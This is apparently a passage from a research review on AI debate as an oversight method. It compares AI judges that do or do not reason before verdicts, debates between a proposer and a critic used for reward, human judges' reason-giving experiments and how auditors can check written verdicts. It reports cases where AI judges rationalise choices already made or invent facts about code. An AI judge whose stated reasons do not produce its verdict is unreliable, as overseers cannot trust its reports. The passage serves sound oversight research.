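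In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) used similar rules in 60 policy debates among ten AI models. They mainly wanted to test whether debaters were overconfident, but they also set up a jury of AI judges. Their prompts told debaters to quote any claim they were rebutting and to answer every major opposing argument. Dropped arguments would count as conceded, and a reply made only in the final speech would carry less weight.

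The judges' prompt was even more demanding. For each major disagreement, the judge had to quote both sides, assess their logic, evidence and rebuttals, and name a winner with at least two sentences of justification. For each dropped argument, the judge had to assess how strong it was before deciding how much the lack of a reply mattered. This rule is less strict than the one the debaters received, and more sensible, since it would stop O4 from deciding the piano debate. Finally, the judge had to write a line-by-line justification that referred to each of the six speeches.

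These instructions still fall short of a reasoned verdict. A judge could cover several minor arguments in one sentence and did not have to list unresolved points. It had to choose one side, with no ties, and its confidence score measured the margin of victory. It also could not use outside knowledge or arguments of its own, which rules out R3.

The judges often disagreed. Prasad and Nguyen used six judges, two copies of each of three models. All six agreed in only 23 of the 60 debates (38.3%), and in seven debates they split three against three. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time, although Prasad and Nguyen had designed the motions to be balanced. They did not rely on the jury for their main findings. These results show that detailed instructions are not enough to make AI judges agree. But they don't show whether writing reasons made the judges worse, because there was no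 comparison jury that only named winners, and policy motions have no answer key.

Jiang and colleagues took a different approach in Disagreement Resolution, a protocol they presented at a machine learning conference in July 2026. Two expert models, called consultants, answer a multiple-choice question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning and lists every specific conflict between the two lines of reasoning. For each conflict, the consultant records whether its own argument is stronger, the other's is, or neither is. It can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange ends when the consultants agree or after five turns.

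The judge reads the consultants' final positions and gives a short justification, a winner and an answer. The winner can be "both" or "neither", and the judge can override the consultants by choosing another listed option. The winner is therefore separate from the answer, which is necessary if the judge is to choose a third answer. The list of conflicts also resembles a list of dispositions, but the consultants write it, and the judge does not have to reply to any entry.

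Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on 620 expert-level questions where the consultants initially disagreed and exactly one of them was right. They used two pairs of consultants and two weak judges. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debate. The gain was 21.3 percentage points when the consultants were GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but 4.3 points when they were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

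Ordinary debate was not a strong baseline here. Judges scored 57.0% when they read arguments from the two consultants, who never responded to each other. The better consultant in each pair was initially right 64.6% of the time, so a judge who knew which one to trust would have done slightly better than the protocol. But this imbalance does not explain the whole gain. When Jiang and colleagues selected questions so that each consultant was right about half the time, Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 settings.

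The judge contributed little to these results. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The experiment therefore supports letting experts change their minds, but provides almost no evidence on whether a judge should write reasons. The protocol also offers little protection when both consultants settle on the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. They assumed that the consultants were broadly honest, and they did not train any model with the protocol.

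The advantage also depended on having a weak judge. Jiang and colleagues ranked three judge models by their performance without help. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, the weakest judge did 6.3 points better with Disagreement Resolution than with debate, while the two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can follow a complicated dispute and learn from the conflict itself.

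## Whether reasoning before the verdict makes AI judges more accurate

In the main debate test, from 2024, judges that reasoned before deciding were no more accurate than judges that answered immediately. Outside debate, newer judges do benefit from reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code. But in nearly all these tests the judge could choose what to reason about, and none required it to reply to every objection.

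### The 2024 test in debate

Kenton and colleagues made this comparison directly in a 2024 study. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, and Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro served as judges. The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine collections, with two possible answers per question. In three collections, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The other six covered subjects such as school mathematics, graduate-level science, formal logic and common misconceptions.

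The default prompt told the judge to state only its answer. The alternative told it to explain its reasoning before answering, considering the strengths and weaknesses of the debaters' arguments. To the researchers' surprise, reasoning first tended to lower accuracy or made no significant difference.

They suggested that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning may disregard better reasoning from the stronger debaters. This is plausible but untested. If true, it would also be a problem for reasoned verdicts, which ask a weak judge to write even more.

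The same study contains a hint in the other direction. The researchers read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve of these were logic puzzles, and the judge made its own logical error in 11 of them. Yet the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. In those cases, the judge needed to engage with a specific objection, which a general instruction to consider strengths and weaknesses does not require.

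The 2024 result is now mostly of historical interest. None of the four judges was a reasoning model, which is a model trained by its developer to work through problems at length before answering. They reasoned only because they were prompted to. To get a weaker judge for their 2026 training experiment, DeepMind researchers switched off the model's chain of thought.

### Reasons before or after the choice

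A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so written reasons can change the answer only if they come first. A judge that writes "Alice, because her diary example was persuasive" chose Alice before it wrote any reason. The explanation may still help a reader, but writing it did not make the choice more accurate.

The instruction to give reasons could still change the verdict, because the judge reads it before choosing. Measuring the effect of order would require comparing judges that give reasons first with judges that give them last. Kenton and colleagues always put the reasons first, so their results cannot show this effect.

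Reasoning models complicate this because they may work through the debate in a hidden chain of thought and settle on an answer before they write anything visible. Even if the visible verdict puts the reasons before the winner, the model may already have chosen, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the choice.

Putting reasons first also has a drawback, because a mistake in an early step can carry through to the answer. If the judge in the piano debate wrongly writes that O3 fails, it will probably accept Alice's answer. Even so, a judge should write its replies to the objections before it chooses, because replies written afterward cannot improve the choice. The published verdict can still open with the answer for the reader's convenience.

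### Judges trained to reason

Most later studies gave judges a simpler task than debate. The judge sees a request and two responses and picks the better one, without anyone arguing for either. Some recent models can run with reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the same model in both modes.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small models from the Qwen3 family. They used RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs, and showed every pair in both orders. These are the results for the largest of the three, which has 4 billion parameters:

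| Type of comparison | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Mathematics, code and similar | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy by about 10.5 percentage points on average and took less than twice the computation. But it was not enough to make a very weak judge accurate. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below the 50% expected from chance on difficult chat and on safety, with or without reasoning.

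Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more stable. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, its verdict stayed the same 91.3% of the time with reasoning and 83.4% without. Its consistency was also higher with reasoning (91.8% against 86.6%) when they added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one response.

On safety, a checklist worked better than reasoning. The researchers listed what a proper refusal should contain and which failures to penalise, then gave the list to judges with reasoning switched off. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 95.3% with the list, compared with 87.7% when it reasoned without it. The middle-sized model improved even more, but the smallest did slightly worse with the list. This is mildly encouraging for reasoned verdicts, which also give the judge a list of points to cover. But those points are objections from the two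 debaters, and they don't give the judge the right standard as the safety checklist did.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency instead of accuracy. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had 13 models compare every pair of answers in both orders. When all six answers came from the same model, and so were similar in quality, even the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of pairs, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 43.6%.

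The researchers suspected that judges were changing their standards from one pair of answers to the next, so they had judges write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair. This reduced conflicts between the two orders by 16.1% and contradictions across whole sets of answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by 11.0%. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, became somewhat more consistent when the researchers raised its reasoning effort.

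The more consistent models in this study also tended to make fewer errors on questions with known answers. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Writing the criteria first serves much the same purpose as listing objections first in a reasoned verdict.

Reasoning does not help on every task. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using three collections of response pairs. The largest gains were again in mathematics and coding. On safety and factual knowledge, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

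They concluded from individual cases that reasoning helps when the judge has to check something, such as a step in a calculation. It adds nothing when the better response is obvious, and it does harm when the judge goes beyond the question and weighs things that don't matter.

Requiring the judge to answer objections could reduce this harm by keeping the judge on the points that the debaters raised. But it could also increase the harm. If Bob objects that Anna's father played the piano badly, for example, the judge has to write about the father's playing.

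Zhang and colleagues also built a router, a program that decides for each comparison whether to use reasoning. It is designed to get as many verdicts right as possible while keeping the average cost within a budget. Anyone running AI debates could similarly ask for a reasoned verdict only where there is a claim to check.

### Debate with a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the closest evidence on what judges do with objections. In its version of debate, the same model plays both proposer and critic. The proposer writes a solution to a problem. The critic reads it and says whether it agrees, but doesn't offer a rival solution. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct.

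The researchers compared this with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. This is a fairer baseline than the older kind because the proposer never has to defend an assigned answer.

The study used 976 problems from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests or a hidden target grid determine whether a solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and solution, so the critic cannot help merely by quoting text the judge has not seen.

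Elasky and colleagues measured performance mainly by macro-F1, which penalises a judge that approves everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". The F1 score for "correct" combines the share of approved solutions that were correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge approved. The score for "incorrect" is calculated the same way from the rejected and incorrect solutions. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 75%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43 because it rejected none of the incorrect solutions.

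Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points of macro-F1 when Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B, by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6. The other two pairings showed no clear difference (+1.4 and −0.2 points), although effects of three to five points could have gone undetected.

The error rates help explain the split. In this table, "judge alone" means the judge saw only the problem and the solution. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

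| Debaters and judge | Judge alone: errors | Critic: errors | Judge after debate: errors | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 21.7% | 10.7% | 12.1% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 24.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 37.0% | 21.9% | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 16.7% | 20.3% | 16.9% | 82% | 31% |
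| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 25.1% | 23.7% | 22.4% | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did alone. After the debate, the judge's error rate was close to the critic's. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic made more errors than the judge, and in the last pairing they were about equally good, so the judge had little to gain from the debate.

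Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold: the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than summarise them as testimony.

Other runs support the condition about the critic. The researchers gave the stored Qwen3.5-122B debates to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself. This judge needed the critic less, and the advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Extra advice without criticism did not help. When two consultants each defended their own solution, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one, and the smallest judge did worse.

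Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and this statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. The benefit was mostly that judges approved fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, the judge wrongly approved a solution in 18.3% of cases after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. If a developer uses the verdicts as rewards, wrong approvals are the most worrying error because they reward the model for faulty work.

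### Checking an objection and ignoring one

One of the programming problems asks for a tree, a branching diagram of connected points. Given the number of points and a target total, the program must build a tree whose branch sizes add up to that total, or report that none exists. The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than the number of points or far too large.

A judge that saw only the program tested it on the examples from the problem statement and one easy case, then approved it. In the debate, the critic objected that the smallest possible total is higher than the program assumed. The debate judge worked this out for itself, then tried a case with three points, which neither debater had used. The smallest possible total for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program accepted a target of 3 and built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge correctly rejected it.

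The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The proposer's program printed 4 when the input was 0, but the right answer was 1. The critic named this input in its final speech, though it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge drew up a table of test cases and wrote in the row for 0 that the program had a special rule for that input and printed 1. The program contains no such rule, but the judge declared the critic wrong with 99% confidence.

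This second case shows why the study is relevant to reasoned verdicts. If the judge had been required to answer each objection and cite the passage supporting its answer, it would have had to look for the line of code with the special rule, and might have noticed that there was no such line. But the judge had, in a sense, already answered the objection, since its table had a row for the input the critic named. It could equally have cited a line that did not exist. Requiring answers therefore improves accuracy only if it makes the judge check them against the source.

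The study also found that judges made two kinds of error, which call for different remedies. When judges approved a bad solution, they had usually checked too little, for example by repeating the proposer's claims or accepting the proposer's rule without testing it. When they rejected a good solution, they had usually relied on a mistaken derivation of their own. Requiring judges to answer critics' objections might reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. On the programming problems, critics objected to a correct solution in 3.0–10.7% of cases, and some of these objections included detailed but false accounts of what the program did. A judge who had to answer them could easily make the same mistake.

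### Telling a judge to check

Elasky and colleagues also tested, almost by accident, whether instructing judges to check makes them do so. In their standard prompt for code, they told the judge to work through an example itself, to distrust the proposer's defence of its own program, to reject a program only if the judge could name an input that makes the program fail, and to approve if in doubt. They then removed all four instructions and reran the judges on the same debates.

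Removing the instructions barely changed the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score after debate (0.833 with them, 0.847 without), but raised its score after consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774. The instructions had therefore made debate look better by lowering the judge's score after consultancy. Without them, debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which the researchers treat as the more trustworthy figure.

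By contrast, the gpt-oss-20B judge's score after debate fell from 0.787 to 0.732 when the instructions were removed. Part of this drop came from formatting. The instructions had apparently helped the judge format its verdicts correctly, and without them the share of verdicts that the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%.

These results suggest that a better prompt may not be enough. The gpt-oss judge had instructions to check but did so in only 31% of the reviewed debates. In another case, the proposer and the critic both correctly accepted a program, but the Qwen judge claimed that it overwrote the last item in a list. A condition just above the line in question prevents this. The researchers suspect that the instruction to give an independent counterexample encouraged the judge to invent one.

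Still, "work through an example" is a vaguer instruction than "answer this objection". The researchers propose more specific instructions for future judges, who would either briefly compare the proposer's view with the critic's before the verdict or state the strongest check that would tell the two views apart. They have not tested either idea.

### Why five pairings are few

Across the five pairings, the judge checked the critic's claims whenever the critic was clearly better than the judge, and checked much less when the critic was no better. Because a better critic and a judge that checks its claims always occurred together, the comparison cannot show whether both are necessary.

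A simpler explanation, that every judge merely copied the critic, would fit the accuracy figures equally well. The judge would then improve greatly in the first three pairings, where the critic was much better, improve slightly in the Qwen3-4B pairing, and get a little worse in the gpt-oss pairing. To see whether checking matters, researchers would need to pair a strong critic with a judge that does not check. If that judge improved anyway, checking would be less important than it looks.

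Both puzzle pairings succeeded, and both failures were on code. The three successful pairings also used more capable models. Task difficulty or general ability could explain some of the difference, and Elasky and colleagues present their rule as a hypothesis.

The figures for checking also have weaknesses. An AI model, Claude Opus, read the verdicts and decided whether each judge had done its own work, and no human has yet verified its ratings. It reviewed only 51 to 89 correct verdicts for each combination of code judge and format. A fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling error, but smaller differences could be. Claude Opus also saw only what the judges wrote, so it would have counted a judge that checked silently as not checking.

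### An experiment on the duty to reply

None of these studies can separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of answering objections. An experiment could separate them by giving the same debates to the same judge and changing only what the judge has to write.

Stored debates are enough to test this. Elasky and colleagues twice re-ran only the judging step on debates they had already collected, and their full set of 976 Qwen3.5-122B debates cost an estimated $58 to generate, not counting the initial solutions. Each judge would get the same maximum number of words before its decision, including any hidden reasoning. Without this limit, a judge that replies to every objection might do better only because it could write more before deciding. Separate groups of judges would produce the four grades of output: a bare winner, free-form reasons, a reply to every objection, and a verdict that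 may adopt neither answer. The bare-winner judges could use their words for private reasoning, and the others would publish their reasons before their choice.

The important comparison is between judges who give free-form reasons and judges who must reply to every objection, because both groups reason but the first can leave objections unanswered. It would also be useful to have one group answer immediately, to repeat the comparison from 2024, and another choose a winner first and reply to the objections afterwards, to show how much the order matters.

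Because every judge reads the same debates, the researchers can count which verdicts change. Suppose the duty to reply corrects 60 verdicts in 976 debates that were wrong with free-form reasons, and makes 30 wrong that were right. The net gain is 3.1 percentage points, and chance alone would rarely produce such an imbalance. If it corrected 50 and made 45 wrong, there would be no reason to think it helped.

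If a judge may answer "neither", some of the test debates, perhaps a third, should be between two wrong answers. When one debater is always right, "neither" is always wrong, so allowing it can only lower the judge's accuracy. The judge that reasons first should be compared with a judge that gives only a verdict but may also answer "neither". Otherwise, the extra option could account for any improvement.

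Requiring judges to reply could hardly make Qwen3.5-35B check more of the critic's claims, because it already checked them in nearly every reviewed debate. The gpt-oss-20B judge has more room to improve, and it should read debates with a much better critic than its own. Those debates would also supply the combination missing from the five pairings.

Another advantage of programming problems is that researchers can check the judge's replies to objections as well as its verdicts. If a critic claims that a program fails on the input 0, researchers can run the program on that input. They could then count how often the judge dismisses a sound objection, accepts a false one, or reaches the right verdict through a false reply.

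## What writing reasons does to human judges

Lawyers have long believed that writing reasons improves a judge's decision. They say "it won't write" when a judge settles on a result, tries to write the opinion supporting it, and finds that the argument fails. Over the past decade, researchers have tested this belief in experiments, mostly by measuring bias. They add a fact or description that should make no difference and test whether writing reasons reduces its influence.

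### Writing before deciding

The best-known result in favour of writing reasons comes from China. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) found that judges who wrote their reasons before deciding paid less attention to an irrelevant fact that made them dislike the defendant. An earlier version, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016), gives the details.

The participants, 145 serving judges on a training course in Zhejiang province, read about a case in which three men robbed a woman in her car. She chased their motorcycle to get her wallet back and hit it, and one of the robbers died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone too far and committed manslaughter. Some also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe,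 so it should not have affected this decision.

Some judges decided straight away, some wrote reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before they could answer. These were the average sentences, in years:

| Procedure | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

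On these figures, writing first removed about three-quarters of the bias. But each group had only about two dozen judges, and the reduction was only marginally significant. The conviction rates are even weaker evidence, because knowing about the bribe made no statistically significant difference to them, whether or not judges wrote first. When judges decided directly, 70.8% convicted the woman if they knew about the bribe and 55.6% if they did not. After writing, the rates were 57.1% and 60.0%.

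The one-minute wait reduced the difference in sentencing as much as writing did, which suggests that the benefit came from stopping to think. But the wait did not reduce the difference in conviction rates, and only 41 judges were in the waiting groups, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Liu also checked whether writing reasons made judges ignore anything unfavourable to a defendant. The same judges sentenced a worker who had stolen from his colleagues, and some learned that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft. Chinese law treats this as a ground for a longer sentence. Learning of it added about a year to the sentence whether the judges wrote first or decided directly, so writing does not seem to have reduced the effect of a fact that was supposed to count.

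### Deciding before writing

In all of these comparisons, some judges wrote reasons and others did not. Liu ran a separate experiment in which every judge wrote reasons, either before or after deciding. In the case they judged, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had hit someone, who then spent 56 days in hospital. By Liu's reading of the law, the driver owed full compensation, however sympathetic his situation. Of the judges who wrote first, 24 out of 37 (65%) awarded the full amount, compared with 14 out of 44 (32%) of those who decided first.

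The judges who decided first were also more confident, averaging 69% against 56%. Liu suggests they used the writing to convince themselves of a decision they had already made. If so, a judge may give a confident verdict with reasons without ever having seriously reconsidered it.

*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) examined how Chinese judges justify decisions influenced by an improper factor. The judges rarely mentioned the factor. Instead, they interpreted legal standards to suit the result, argued about whether a law applied, found or denied causation, or drew different conclusions from the same facts.

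In the robbery case, a judge who wants to punish a corrupt official could easily justify doing so by writing that the danger had passed once the robbers fled, or that anyone who drives into a motorcycle should foresee a death. Both are respectable legal points, and a reader couldn't tell that the judge looked for them because of the bribe.

Other experiments found the same kind of omission. Liu describes one by Spamann and Klöhn in which judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant, but their written reasons discussed only precedent, law and policy. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) then studied precedent in China, where judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. The judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, and the cases seemed to influence their decisions, yet their written reasons rarely mentioned the cases. The judges left precedent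 out because the rules did not let them rely on it openly, not because following it is wrong. A rule about what may appear in a judgment can therefore make the stated reasons less faithful.

### How both results can be true

Writing reasons can change a decision while the judge is still making it. Suppose a judge is inclined to convict the woman in the robbery case, mainly because of the bribe. The bribe is irrelevant to self-defence, so when the judge starts to write, the judge has to find another ground for the conviction. If the other grounds look weak, the judge may acquit or choose a shorter sentence.

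Once the judge has decided, the search for grounds serves to justify the decision, and the judge can stop after finding one respectable argument for it. Hard cases are especially vulnerable to this because they have respectable arguments on both sides, and researchers choose hard cases for these experiments.

A judge who is asked for reasons first may still decide privately while reading the file, so the written reasons may not determine the decision. This could be why the bribe still seemed to add a few months to sentences from judges who wrote their reasons first, although a difference that small could also be chance.

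In many courts, judges decide a case and have a law clerk draft the opinion. Liu (2018) tested a similar arrangement and found that it reinforced the judges' biases. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes a court in Shenzhen where the judge makes an initial decision, an AI model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises them. Liu and Li argue that this may strengthen whatever the judge already believed, but their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence.

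### Where reasons made little difference

In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) studied whether officials make better policy when they have to explain it. They needed thousands of participants, so they tested ordinary Americans rather than officials. Before choosing a policy, some participants had to explain their views in a few sentences, some had to complete a simple cost-benefit calculation, some had to do both, and the rest did neither.

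Among 4,679 Democrats and Republicans, support for a highway bill was about 30 percentage points higher when people's own party backed it, and giving reasons left this gap almost unchanged. The margin of error was roughly five or six points either way, so giving reasons is unlikely to have removed more than a fifth of the gap. The calculation, by contrast, reduced the gap by 10.9 points.

A second experiment, with 1,975 people, used a standard test of framing. People chose between a safe and a risky policy for dealing with a disease, and the risky one was 28.3 points more popular when the description counted deaths instead of lives saved. Giving reasons reduced this framing effect by 4.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Doing both tasks reduced it much more, to 12.9 points, compared with 26.8 among people who did neither.

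The third experiment, with 1,171 people, came closest to showing a clear benefit from giving reasons. Support for a crop insurance programme was almost the same whether it would create 500 jobs or 2,500. Giving reasons made people more sensitive to the number of jobs by 10.1 points, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

Chen and Libgober think that giving reasons failed to reduce the effect of party loyalty because loyalty affects careful thinking as well as snap judgements. Someone who wants to support their party's bill can usually find a plausible reason. The instructions may not have helped either, since being told to explain an attitude suggests that you should already have one. For the calculation, people instead had to say what half an hour off a journey was worth to them, a question with no obvious party answer. Doing the calculation reduced the effect of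 party loyalty even when people got the arithmetic wrong.

Chen and Libgober cite studies with conflicting results on whether having to justify a judgement reduces bias. Christensen and Moynihan found that asking politicians to justify their views made their reasoning more biased, perhaps because politicians are practised at explaining away inconvenient data. But Bolsen, Druckman and Cook substantially reduced the influence of party cues by telling people to be even-handed and warning them that they would have to justify their judgement. Because people were told both things, the request to be even-handed may have caused the reduction.

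In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tried something closer to a reply to both sides. They sent a questionnaire to Swedish professional judges and lay judges, who have no legal training but decide criminal cases alongside the professionals. It described an assault trial in which a witness had recently served two years for weapons offences. Participants rated how much this damaged his credibility, from not at all to strongly. Half of the questionnaires first asked for reasons the conviction would matter and reasons it would not.

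Of the 239 professional judges who answered, 96 listed reasons and 143 did not. In the first group, 79% said that the conviction did not matter, compared with 76% in the second. Seven judges in the second group and none in the first thought it counted clearly or strongly against the witness. Among 372 lay judges, the small difference went the other way: 61% of those who listed reasons said that the conviction did not matter, compared with 63% of the others. Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that listing reasons reduced the weight professional judges gave to the conviction, and a 38% probability for lay judges. They call the main result inconclusive.

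There was little bias to reduce, since most participants already thought the conviction was irrelevant. Zenker and colleagues calculated that they would need a sample of nearly 13 million to detect an effect as small as the one they saw across both groups, but Sweden had 667 professional judges in its municipal courts. The professionals were also less likely to return the longer questionnaire, so those who listed reasons may have been unusually patient or cautious.

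### What carries over to AI judges

Two studies of cases in which a legal rule conflicts with fairness provide the most direct comparison of people and AI models. For example, a rule might bar a claim filed one day late even though the claimant was in hospital. Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four experiments on such cases in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*. They found that judges who justify their decisions in writing tend to follow the formal rule more closely, according to Katz's research page, *Judicial Decision Making*. This matches what happened in the motorcycle case.

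Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, then compared people with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models, which shows that an effect found in people may be absent in a model. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Writing reasons pushes people towards the rule, but models that already follow it almost every time have little room to move, so the result doesn't show that reasons never affect AI judges. Newer models do judge mathematics and code better when they reason first.

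An AI judge also lacks some of the pressures on a human judge. A person has to work harder to defend a weak result than a strong one, which is a reason to reconsider the weak one. A language model can write five hundred words for either with equal ease, so it may be very practised at justifying what it has already chosen. A human judge also has a reputation to protect and may fear being reversed by a higher court. An AI judge may have no such concerns unless its developers create something similar, for instance by penalising it in training whenever an auditor overturns one of its verdicts.

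However, the experiments put little of this pressure on judges either. The robbery case had no court of appeal, so fear of reversal cannot explain why writing seemed to help there. Liu tested publicity separately by telling some judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously. The case was an insurance claim for a man who died doing something heroic but reckless. The average award was 740,909 yuan with the warning and 678,571 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anonymous discussion by students is a weak substitute for an appeal, and only about fifty judges took part, so the null result is weak evidence about how reputation affects judges in a real court.

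Of these findings, the one about order probably applies best to AI judges, since the order of reasons and choice matters for language models too. The evidence on delegation counts against having one AI model pick the winner and another write the verdict. The Chinese judges' silence about precedent is a reason to let an AI judge cite knowledge from outside the debate, because a ban might only hide its use.

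Chen and Libgober cite a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which concluded that having to answer to an unknown audience does not reduce bias if people cannot think of any new way to approach the problem. In an AI debate, the losing side's objections may give judges a new approach, which these experiments did not provide. But no experiment here required judges to reply to each of an opponent's objections, so the human evidence on this requirement is as limited as the evidence from AI.

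The human studies also provide little evidence about whether reasons make verdicts correct. The robbery case was based on real cases that Chinese judges had decided differently, and it has no known correct verdict. A court that gives the woman eight months whether or not it knows about the bribe shows no bias, but its verdict is still wrong if she acted lawfully.

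## What an auditor can check in a written verdict

Most of the experiments on human judges compared groups of decisions, so they could show that judges were biased but not that a particular decision was wrong. An auditor often has only one verdict and needs to know whether to rely on it.

### Five questions about one verdict

Suppose the judge in the piano debate accepts Alice's answer, that Anna wrongs her dead father by selling his piano, and publishes a reply to each of Bob's three objections. An auditor with the transcript can ask five separate questions:

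1. Did the judge answer every material objection? The auditor lists the objections in the transcript and looks for each one in the verdict. Alice never replied to O3, that a wrong needs a victim who exists, so a careless judge might easily leave it out.
2. Do the cited passages say what the judge claims? If the judge credits Alice with answering O3 in round 2, the auditor can read round 2 and find no such answer.
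3. Does each step follow? The secretly read diary shows that people can suffer wrongs they never feel. It does not show that the dead can, because the diary's owner is alive.
4. Does the judge treat like cases alike? In another debate, a hospital might use a dead patient's body in a way he had forbidden. If the judge accepts O3 there, it needs to explain how the piano case differs.
5. Did the stated reasons produce the decision? The judge may have chosen Alice because she spoke first and looked for reasons afterwards.

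An auditor with no opinion about promises can check coverage and citations against the transcript. Checking whether a step follows is harder, even one step at a time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each person saw a single step of a longer argument. The participants caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The auditor needs the judge's other verdicts to compare like cases, and has to rerun the judge or examine its internals to find out what produced a decision.

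When a verdict names only the winner, the auditor can still run the judge on debates with known answers and count how often it is right. If the judge is right about 80% of the time, around 250 debates are enough to measure its accuracy to within five percentage points. The auditor can also swap the debaters' order and see whether the winner changes. This can reveal an influence on the verdict that the judge would never write down, such as a preference for whoever speaks first. These tests measure the judge's overall behavior, but they cannot locate the mistake in a single verdict. Measuring accuracy also requires known answers, which are scarcest for the questions people most want AI debate to settle.

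### Checking three replies out of ten

The verdict in a long debate might contain ten dispositions, one for each objection. Suppose the auditor has time to check three of them, chosen at random. If one disposition is faulty, the auditor has a 30% chance of choosing it. If two are faulty, 56 of the 120 possible selections miss both, so the chance of choosing at least one is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

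These figures are correct only if the auditor recognises every fault in the dispositions they check. If the auditor misses one in five of those faults, the chance of catching a single faulty disposition falls to 24%.

A 30% chance of finding a fault gives little protection to someone relying on one verdict, because a single objection that still stands can defeat an answer. To have a 90% chance of finding one fault, the auditor must check nine of the ten dispositions. Sampling works much better for assessing a judge over many verdicts. If 20 verdicts each contain one faulty disposition and the auditor checks three dispositions in each, the auditor will find six faults on average and has less than one chance in a thousand of finding none.

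The auditor should choose the sample only after the judge has published the verdict, so that the judge cannot take care with only the dispositions the auditor will read. The auditor should also draw the sample from the objections in the transcript, since the judge's list may omit some.

The losing debater could make the search much faster. Bob has followed the whole debate and wants to overturn the verdict, so the auditor could ask him to name the worst disposition, then check that one. If Bob can recognise the fault, the auditor needs one check instead of ten. He may complain about a sound disposition instead, but then the auditor has wasted only one check.

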